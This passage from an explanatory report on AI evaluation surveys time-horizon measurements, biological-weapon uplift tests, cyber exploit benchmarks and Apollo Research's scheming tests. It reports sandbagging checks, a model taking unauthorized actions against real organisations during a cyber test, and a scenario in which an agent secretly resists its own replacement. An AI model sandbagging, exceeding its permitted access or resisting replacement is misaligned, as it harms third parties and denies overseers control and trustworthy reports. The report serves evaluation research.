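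One of the original paper's main authors answered critics in a note for METR in January 2026. He conceded many of their points, agreeing that the error bars were wide and seeing little reason to care whether one model was 10 or 20% ahead of another. He also warned that horizons differ enormously between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must use a computer by looking at the screen. But he stood by the long-run growth rate, because horizons had grown so much that a twofold or threefold error in any one model's score would barely change the trend.

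He was more cautious about extrapolation. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing one assumption about how growth speeds up can move the predicted arrival of an AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to guide that assumption.

The work by ErnestScribbler and by Nguyen and Fithian gives good reason to trust METR's calculations. But both used METR's tasks and timings, so neither could show that the tasks were representative. Showing that would take a second organization with its own tasks and paid experts.

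### Comparisons with work inside AI companies

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published on November 18, 2026, measures how its agents perform on its researchers' actual work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). A 46% success rate suggests a 50% time horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure.

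*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares results at 80% reliability and finds a much larger gap. Naam extrapolated METR's trend using models' scores on a general index of AI ability, and got horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's for the same models. For the best models available on September 1, his extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's estimate, which implies that OpenAI's estimate is about 12 minutes. Naam argues that the gap arises because real work is messy, while benchmark designers have to choose tasks that a computer can mark.

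Naam's comparison has weaknesses. It uses extrapolated horizons rather than ones METR measured, and some of the tasks that employees give to agents may be impossible, an objection he discusses. If a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could pass more than 75% of them, so none could reach 80% reliability. This could partly explain why the gap looks so much larger at 80% than at 50%.

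Much of the gap at 50% may arise because the two measurements are based on different people's working speeds. METR times people who are new to a project. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of real fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times. If the same ratio applied to longer tasks, 27 hours of a newcomer's work would take an insider 1.5 to 5.4 hours. OpenAI's result falls within that range, if its researchers judged length by their own pace. The two measurements may therefore conflict less than they seem to, but reading "27 hours" as more than three days of an experienced employee's work would overestimate what these models can do.

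The company data can't replace METR's measure yet. OpenAI chose the tasks and reported the results, and its tasks aren't available for testing other companies' models. Kwa and colleagues found that models performed worse on messier tasks but were improving on them about as quickly as on cleaner ones. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to show whether progress on real work is slower in general.

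### From testing models to reviewing companies

METR is small for an organization with this much influence. Eleven people contributed to the November 2026 report. In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR sought around $15 million for 2026, about $5 million for each of its three areas of work (risk assessment, capabilities and monitoring).

METR takes no payment for its evaluations and no donations from AI companies. But companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free use of their models, which supports its research and engineering as well as its tests. That access can be worth a lot, since Udinmwen reports researchers using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. A developer could slow METR down by withdrawing it.

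Since 2025, METR has increasingly examined how companies manage risk, as well as what their models can do. When evaluating GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). In October 2025, it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of whether AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR also investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

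METR now proposes that developers work with it to find out whether training might be hiding signs of serious misalignment, whether a company's agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR can't answer any of these questions by measuring time horizons, because the answers depend on a company's incidents, monitoring and internal use of AI.

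*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) will be much harder for outsiders to check than METR's time-horizon measurements. METR publishes the data and code for those measurements, so a blogger and two statisticians could test its calculations. For the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them, but nobody outside the two organizations can check whether the redacted evidence supports those conclusions.

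## Biological tests and the small number of experts who can write them

Anyone can download METR's data and rerun its time-horizon calculations, but outsiders can't check most biological tests this way because the test writers keep most of the questions private. Few readers could judge the questions anyway, because doing so takes years of laboratory experience. As a result, much of the published evidence on AI and biological weapons comes from tests that one nonprofit, SecureBio, wrote or helped to write.

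### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best known of these tests is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in April 2025. Its developers came mainly from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, according to the center's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*. The test has 322 questions about practical work with viruses. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio chose laboratory methods that have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left out openly hazardous material. The test therefore covers skills that a weapon-maker might need, but its questions don't ask how to make a weapon.

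Dozens of virologists with doctorates contributed to the questions. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks models' scores, describes the tested knowledge as important for competent laboratory work, hard to find through web searches, and validated by expert peer review.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that questions of this kind come with four to ten statements, and the test-taker must identify all the true ones. One mistake loses the whole question. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If the errors are independent, the expert gets the whole question right only 22% of the time, because 0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22. Someone who judges 91% of statements correctly would score about 62%. A score nearly three times as high can therefore reflect a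 much smaller difference in accuracy on individual statements.

The expert baseline is close to that 22%. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, an announcement of the test, reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet but not AI or colleagues. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered.

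Scores have kept rising. TakeoverBench lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 48%. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and became the first OpenAI model to outscore every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio measured about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol that summer. Differences of a few points between models mean little, because testers sometimes use different software around the model or treat refusals differently.

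Once a model beats every expert, the expert baseline no longer measures how much further the next model has gone. One way to set a higher baseline is to let experts work together, as they would in a real laboratory. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant for a study of how a group of experts does on the VCT. The VCT also came late. According to its announcement, public models had overtaken experts many months before anyone could confirm it.

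### Shared questions and shared authors

The leading American developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) have all cited SecureBio's tests in model cards or risk frameworks, according to SecureBio's own *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). Developers' documents support parts of this account. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted by TakeoverBench, describes the VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". Newer companies also use the VCT. Reflection AI tested its first open-weight model on a text-only version, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

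SecureBio has written several other tests. It modeled two of them on the VCT, one covering molecular biology and the other especially worrying human pathogens, so a weakness in the VCT's format could affect all three. It also made ABC-Bench, which gives AI agents computer tasks that combine biology and programming. According to *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported results from the test.

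SecureBio also helps developers make their models safer. Mueller and Donoughe report that it supplied training datasets and lists of dangerous topics, which developers used to filter the training data for several frontier models. Filtering could remove dangerous knowledge that a test can only detect. But if SecureBio's biologists failed to recognize a topic as dangerous, both the filter and the test might miss it, and a good score would then be falsely reassuring.

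Government testing relies partly on the same organizations. SecureBio has a biology contract with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a share of a contract to provide biological evaluations for the EU's AI Office. FutureHouse created the LAB-Bench questions that the British and American institutes have used.

An older and more public alternative is WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. A team led by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data, published this set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in 2024. The team could release the questions because they cover knowledge that is close to dangerous but not dangerous itself. Nathaniel Li, Long Phan and Dan Hendrycks worked on both WMDP and the VCT. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models on eight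 biology tests and found that several already matched or beat experts on the biology part of WMDP, so a new model's high score on that part is no longer informative. Justen also worked on the VCT.

This overlap extends to studies that could show whether the written tests predict anything. Seven SecureBio researchers co-authored Zhang and colleagues' trial, and at least five of its eight sets of tasks came from SecureBio. Alex Kleinman of Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, helped write ABC-Bench and was one of three lead authors of the largest laboratory trial so far. Luca Righetti of METR, a senior author of the same trial, also worked with two SecureBio researchers on STREAM, a standard for how developers should report biological and chemical tests.

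The field is so small that the people who know enough to run a trial will often be the people who wrote the tests. This overlap doesn't imply bad faith, but it leaves few qualified critics who have no stake in the results.

The contractor Nemesys Insights offers a partial alternative. Its staff work on terrorism as well as weapons science, and it has experts grade whole attack plans instead of answers to questions. Amazon used it for the trial that Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, and Reflection AI used it for a small planning trial of Beam. Grading plans could reveal problems that a set of virology questions would miss, though this contractor, too, now serves two developers.

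### Why so few people can write or grade the tests

A good question writer needs hands-on experience with viruses and has to know which problems hold people up in the laboratory. Choosing what to test also requires knowing which of those problems would matter to someone making a weapon. Some of the knowledge about weapons is classified, so only people with a security clearance can use it, and even they can't put it into a question for a company's uncleared staff. There appears to be no public count of people who know all this and have time to spare from their own research.

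The demand for such people grows as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express a question's value for telling leading models apart as

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z, which runs from 0 to 1, is how far the question has leaked or developers have trained for it. φ is largest when θ equals c, because a question is of little use if all or none of the leading models can answer it. A fully leaked question is worth nothing. As c rises, writers have to keep finding harder questions, and fewer people are able to write them. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost rises at an increasing rate. Their argument isn't specific to biology.

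SecureBio's World-Class Bio test has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists in the world have, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. Even comparing models with people is difficult at this level. The only expert GPT-5.5 did not outscore had answered just two questions.

To set human baselines for ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues looked for biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience, at least a year of relevant laboratory work and at least two years of programming. They got between 9 and 13 usable results per task. The experts spent 175 hours in total and received $200 for each completed task, with a limit of five hours, so the pay was roughly $40 an hour. The baselines are rough because so few people took each task. On the task with nine experts, the average score was 20%, plus or minus 9 points. These experts only took the test, and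 writing one takes longer.

Even full-time evaluators get little time to test a model. SecureBio had a week with GPT-5.5 before its release. Three SecureBio scientists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, spent about 22 hours in conversation with the model. Two of them had difficulty judging the model's knowledge of their specialties because it refused so often.

Publishing a test's questions makes errors easier to find but can also invalidate the test. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, a few participants found the full text of questions from LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early. Keeping the questions private avoids this, but then only the few people with access can check them for errors.

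Humanity's Last Exam also shows that light review can let errors through. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI gathered its very hard questions from specialists in many fields. Reviewers didn't have to verify an answer fully if doing so would take more than about five minutes. FutureHouse checked the text-only biology and chemistry questions in 2025 and estimated that about 29% of the official answers conflicted with published research. On a test with that error rate, a model that always gave the right answer would score only about 71%. No evidence suggests that the VCT has nearly as many errors, and its review was probably more careful. But FutureHouse could check Humanity's Last Exam because its questions were public.

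Some tests also need specialists to grade them. In a study by Gupta and colleagues, 139 people wrote biological attack plans, and 45 of them wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with AI. Counting the revised versions separately, there were 184 plans. At least two of the study's 12 biology experts had to read each plan, or about 31 plans per expert, before any extra reviews to settle disagreements. Separate experts in terrorism, policing or intelligence judged whether an attacker could carry out the plan without being caught. Gupta and colleagues list the cost of this grading as a limitation, and suggest that AI could do the first round if experts check its work.

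The shortage is probably worst for tests of whether AI could help create new kinds of weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-2. Few people could recognize a workable new idea, and trying it out would be dangerous and illegal. Mueller and Donoughe call measuring help for "super-experts" the most challenging of the hard cases they plan to study. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but judged that the same level of testing would probably be too shallow for more powerful models. It urged Anthropic to develop new tests with outside organizations and run more trials with human participants.

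### Trials with human participants

Uplift trials compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet, so they can show whether a model that does well on the VCT is much help to a beginner.

AI can make a large difference to novices' performance on written and computer tasks. Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 biology novices. Ten had no science or engineering background and answered written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long task either with or without AI. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, though the novices' generous time limits may explain part of that lead.

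The study also found that AI models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't using the models' full capabilities. About 90% of participants had little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards.

The results in the laboratory were very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on an eight-week trial that Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. Using a harmless virus, they worked on five tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but their only instruction was safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI. The researchers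 randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models without the usual biology filters, and 76 to use the internet alone.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance. The group with AI did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. More of them also got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

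The trial therefore rules out an enormous effect in mid-2025, but the effect could still be large enough to worry about. The trial also had less statistical power than planned, because the tasks were much harder than expected. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks. At the success rates observed, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. A much larger trial would be expensive, since this one already took about 22,600 hours of participants' time.

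Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap between written tests and laboratory results. The VCT and similar tests consist of technical questions written by experts, but novices may not be able to ask such questions or spot a bad answer. Participants may also have used AI poorly. About 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, for example, although a photograph could have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

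A later analysis attributed some of the failures to the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a study by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. The study focused on a step that participants did entirely on a computer, where AI should have been most useful. The original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as choosing the right materials, but many of them had requested wrong ones too, and only 29 went on to use the right materials with the right method. Of those 29, 12 completed the task, a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% of the original 56.

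So a lack of manual skill may have held people back less than it first appeared, but the 41% could be too optimistic. The people who made the right choices may have been more capable or careful, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done with the right materials. They also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the earlier mistakes and handled badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial might find more uplift, which is reasonable, but the forecast comes partly from the organization whose written tests the original trial had called into question.

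Amazon's trial falls between a written test and laboratory work. Gupta and colleagues gave 527 non-experts a fictional attacker, a target and a budget, and asked them to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper. Some used an unreleased AI model from the start, some used only public tools such as internet search, and some began without the model and then used it to improve their plans. Before the study, the researchers defined material uplift as an improvement in at least one measure of quality by at least a tenth of its range, with statistically significant results for both new and revised plans.

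By that rule, the model gave material uplift only for radiological weapons. After Amazon retrained it and updated its filters, a repeat test found no uplift above the threshold. Biology showed the least uplift of the four areas. Reviewers rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of the biological plans, compared with 69% of the chemical ones. The result is reassuring about that model, but the rule was demanding, since a large improvement only in new plans wouldn't have counted. Nobody can test whether the experts' estimates of success were right, either.

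In the trials, models that had outscored virologists on written tests helped novices answer hard biology questions, but in mid-2025 they gave novices much less help with laboratory work than forecasters had expected. The evidence on laboratory work comes from models more than a year old, and VCT scores have risen considerably since then.

### The dispute over the novice

These trials test people with little training, on the assumption that the danger comes from someone who lacks knowledge that AI could supply. For biology, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course in a relevant subject and excluded anyone with a completed biology degree. Such people are worth studying because they vastly outnumber trained biologists, so even a small improvement in each person's chances could matter, and because they start with so little knowledge that any help should show.

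One reply is that the main obstacle for novices is a lack of tacit knowledge. Biologists often learn by practice what no protocol explains, such as how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample clean. If that reply is right, a model's ability to answer written questions matters much less.

In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that this view lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques within days with supervision and within weeks without it. Learning to diagnose a problem that no manual describes takes years, but they believe the simplest route to harm doesn't require that skill. They point to the 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, who take part each year in iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. Many of those students, however, have teachers, equipment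 and each other, which a lone attacker might lack.

Active Site's trial supports both sides. More than half the people without AI learned to grow cells by themselves, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. But about 94% of participants failed to finish the core tasks after eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. The reanalysis suggests that some of those failures came from bad advice rather than poor technique, a problem that better models could fix.

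Another possible obstacle is getting the materials and equipment. Active Site provided a laboratory and supplies, so its trial couldn't measure how hard they are to get. Amazon's participants had to plan how to get what they needed but never tried to buy anything. No written test can show whether a supplier would notice a suspicious order. If materials are the main obstacle, screening DNA orders would improve safety more than writing more virology questions would.

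Another objection is that the people most worth worrying about already have some skill. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio judged that the model's refusals probably limited its value to novices, but that it might still help experienced people find a project's main obstacles and choose a direction. Its scientists later found that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards gave "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks with both harmless and harmful uses, although the model still needed human judgment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, raises the possibility that experts in neighboring fields, who would already know how to work in a laboratory, could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

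Nobody knows the real numbers, but an invented example shows why the choice of attacker matters. Suppose 10,000 novices each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, and 20 skilled people each have a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of successes is 0.1 from the novices and 0.2 from the skilled people. If AI doubled everyone's chances, the skilled people would account for two-thirds of the added danger, and trials with novices would miss that share. If AI instead made novices ten times as likely to succeed and didn't help skilled people, the novices would account for all the added danger.

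There is little evidence about skilled users. In a planning trial for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, although no plan was fully workable. No laboratory trials with experienced people appear to have been published. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five real cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for biology research that the company considered risky. Five cases can't show how common such use is or what the scientists intended, but none of the scientists were untrained beginners, the group most of the trials were designed to study.

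## Cyberattack tests and the cost of building them

Experts need hours to grade a biological attack plan, but a computer can usually check at once whether a hacking attempt worked, because success means reading a secret file. Partly for this reason, more organizations write cyber tests than biology tests. But several cyber tests became too easy for the best models in 2026, and replacing them can take months of work or require expensive material.

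### Puzzles, known flaws and simulated networks

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, a model looks for a hidden piece of text, the flag, in a program or website deliberately made insecure. These puzzles mostly test single skills, such as breaking a weak code or spotting an error in a program. Cybench, which university researchers put together in 2024, has 40 puzzles from four hacking competitions. Anthropic started with Cybench when it began running cyber evaluations in February 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own sets of tasks, the hardest of which typically require more than ten years' experience, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

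Other tests use real flaws that programmers have already found and fixed. CyberGym gives a model descriptions of 1,507 such flaws and requires it to write inputs that crash the faulty programs. An input counts only if it doesn't also crash the repaired version. Crashing a program doesn't by itself give an attacker control of it, so two newer tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, require an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to gain unauthorized access. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It has 16 checkpoints for each flaw, so a model can earn partial credit.

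A simulated company network, or cyber range, tests whether a model can plan a long attack and recover from mistakes. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, ending with control of the whole network. Another, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system.

Most of these tests contain a weakness that the designers know about. FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges from the security company Irregular, instead gives a model current software or hardware and a goal, with no planted flaw or planned route, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

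### Who wrote the tests in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports five cyber tests. Anthropic built one itself, a test called OSS-Fuzz in which the model searches for new flaws in open-source software, and developed another with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Academics led the work on ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Irregular wrote the fifth, CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios. AISI also tested the model on its own cyber ranges.

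OpenAI uses a similar mix. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists 15 internal cyber ranges at OpenAI, along with subsets OpenAI chose from two outside tests. Irregular and AISI have also tested OpenAI's models.

CyScenarioBench is used by the most developers. Epoch AI found scores for it in documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, and confirmed with Irregular that the scores were comparable. Outsiders can therefore compare results across four companies, which is rare, but the comparison carries the same risk of shared errors as the virology test.

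ExploitGym is less independent of AI developers than its academic origin suggests. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, led the project, but their collaborators included Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies have the computing power and security knowledge to improve such a test, but they also helped write a test that outsiders use to judge their models.

Cyber tests still come from a much wider range of organizations than biology tests do. Epoch AI combined about fifteen of them into one index, including tests built by universities, Microsoft, AISI, two security companies and the AI developers. But most of these tests measure how well a model builds exploits, and only Microsoft's is explicitly about defense. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no test for finding flaws in source code that the best models hadn't already mastered, although it thought Anthropic's private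 OSS-Fuzz test might come close.

### Current scores

Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer tell them apart. The highest recent scores come from several developers and testers. They include the score of OpenAI's specialized hacking model, which Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) describes.

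| Test | Written by | Recent high score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | University researchers | Near the maximum, Claude Mythos Preview | Epoch AI |
| CyberGym | University researchers | Near the maximum, Claude Mythos Preview | Epoch AI |
| ExploitBench | University researchers | 100%, GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| Firefox 147 | Anthropic and Mozilla | 98%, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic |
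| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | 59%, GPT-6 Astra | Irregular |
| ExploitGym | Berkeley and collaborators | 48.5%, GPT-6 Cyber | Radar Digital |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular | 38%, GPT-6 Astra | Irregular |

The first four tests in the table have little or no room left to measure better models. Anthropic has dropped CyberGym from its system cards for this reason. ExploitGym may have less room left than it appears, because its designers told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% of its flaws allow a full exploit in the default setting. If that also holds for OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Cyber has already exploited 69 to 81% of the flaws that allow a full exploit.

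Saturated tests caused confusion in spring 2026. Anthropic had described Mythos Preview as a leap in hacking ability, but skeptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. According to Epoch AI, the disagreement arose because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and many of the tests were nearly saturated. When Epoch AI included newer tests, it estimated that the released version was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (range 3 to 13) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (range 1 to 5). These ranges overlap, so the gap between the two models could be small.

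A test can also go from too hard to too easy between one model and the next. On Zero Energy, the network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into every time, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The two newer models now differ on this test only in speed and cost. The median successful run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

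Models' ability to evade detection has changed much less. On Irregular's shorter exercises, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although it solved every network attack and every exploitation task on average. An attacker who can break in but is easily noticed would do worse against a company with a good security team, and Zero Energy had no such team. AISI was already working on tests with active defenses in the spring, The Decoder reported.

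### The price of a harder test

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* described a request to EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that building it responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws on the exploit market. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

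Buying 40 unpublished flaws for a test, the same number as Cybench has tasks, would therefore cost $2 million to $4 million, not including the work of writing the testing code. Even the lower figure is more than an eighth of what METR sought for all its work in 2026. The purchase would also lose value quickly, because a responsible evaluator would want the software's maker to fix each flaw, and a public fix would reveal it.

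This price applies to one test design, in which the evaluator knows the answers in advance. A cheaper design uses flaws that became public only recently. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench but 39% on a version with flaws from June to August 2026, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 11.5%. The models may have seen the older flaws during training, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, the update made the test useful again without anyone having to outbid a government. However, someone would have to keep updating the test, and it doesn't measure whether a model can find flaws that nobody knows about.

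FrontierCyber tests that ability by leaving the search to the model. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system, and Irregular is reporting them to the makers. But nobody knows beforehand how hard a challenge is, or whether it is possible. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges Irregular had predicted to be easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, so the predictions were only partly right. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor its predecessor solved any in the top category, Elite. Those targets may be too hard for the models, or they may have no usable flaw.

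AI could also supply flaws for new tests. The Firefox test started from crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had discovered. But a test built this way covers the kinds of flaw that an existing model can find, so it may miss the ones that would matter most with a stronger model.

### Time, computing and staff

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to last "a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

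Part of the difficulty is that models improve while a range is being built. AISI estimated in its trends report that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling at least every eight months up to mid-2025. At that rate, it grows by about 50% in the five months needed to build such a range. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR found for its own tasks in November 2026, it would grow 2.6-fold. Designers therefore have to make the range so much harder than current models can handle that they can't check whether any model can make progress on it.

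Running a range costs little by comparison. Constantin gives median costs of $168 per successful run for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so a dozen runs cost a few thousand dollars. Large collections of tasks cost more. The version of ExploitGym that Anthropic used has 869 flaws, each with a time limit of up to six hours. If every attempt took six hours and cost about $10 an hour, the rate for GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, trying each flaw once would cost more than $50,000. That is roughly the price of one unpublished flaw, but the evaluator would have to pay it again for every new model.

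Limits on access can matter as much as money. Testers told Axios that they often share a single, capped connection and sometimes get only days with a model before release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours would take nearly eight days one after another, so AISI must have run several at once, which a tester with a tightly capped connection couldn't do.

There is little public evidence on the competition for security staff. Evaluators presumably compete with software companies, banks and AI developers, and demand is probably rising. Anthropic, for example, has committed up to $100 million in model credits to its defensive program for Mythos Preview. AISI has its own cyber team but still brought in SpecterOps for Zero Energy, which suggests that even a government has trouble finding people who can design a realistic, well-defended network.

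### Is expertise scarcer in biology?

A shortage of experts seems to limit test-building less in cybersecurity than in biology. When Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, Anthropic found no public exploit test hard enough for it. Academics released ExploitBench and ExploitGym within about a month. Nothing comparable has happened in biology, where few people can write the tests.

Automatic grading also makes cyber tests easier to repeat. ExploitBench's checking program reruns an exploit with the computer's memory arranged in different ways, so a model can't pass by copying a memory address that worked once. Biology has no equivalent program for checking open-ended answers. In *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge and three experts scored models' responses to chemical and biological questions. The AI judge ranked the responses in a similar order to the experts but scored them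 18 to 24 points higher on a 100-point scale, so the researchers used it only to compare models, not to measure how dangerous they were. Anthropic ran automated biology tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 but still needed experts to judge whether the model's ideas were new.

Machine grading can be wrong, however. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions were too vague to identify the intended flaw. In ExploitGym, a model sometimes exploits a different flaw from the one it was given, so a language model has to check each success. In Anthropic's tests, the model that made the attempt also judged it. Designers can reduce such errors, but they need security experts to find them.

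There is little sign that the need for legal permission limits this work. Most of these tests run on copies of software or on networks that the testers control, so the testers generally do not need another company's consent. Selling or sharing unpublished flaws could raise legal problems, but Canal's complaint was about the price.

The need for safe test environments is a more serious limit. AISI deliberately left internet access on in one test of Claude Mythos 5, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI has since stopped allowing such access by default. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models reached real systems, all in tests built by the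 same outside partner. One AI company had told Canal that he didn't need to buy flaws because its model could look for new ones on the open internet, but few evaluators could responsibly do that after these incidents.

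## Apollo Research and tests for deception and scheming

The nine runs in which Claude Mythos 5 affected real people began as a test of hacking skill. Finding out whether a model would deceive its developers takes a different kind of test, and Apollo Research, a small London company, has done much of the outside work on it. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, puts Apollo's staff at about 20 and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as developers whose models the company has tested before release.

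Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines scheming as an AI covertly and strategically pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. A model that openly refuses an instruction or gets something wrong by accident isn't scheming.

### How a scheming test works

The tester writes a scenario and gives the model tools to act in it. For example, an AI agent assigned to raise a fictional company's sales might find in the company's files a plan to replace it with a model that has a different goal. The agent can continue its work, tell a manager about the conflict, or secretly try to stop the replacement.

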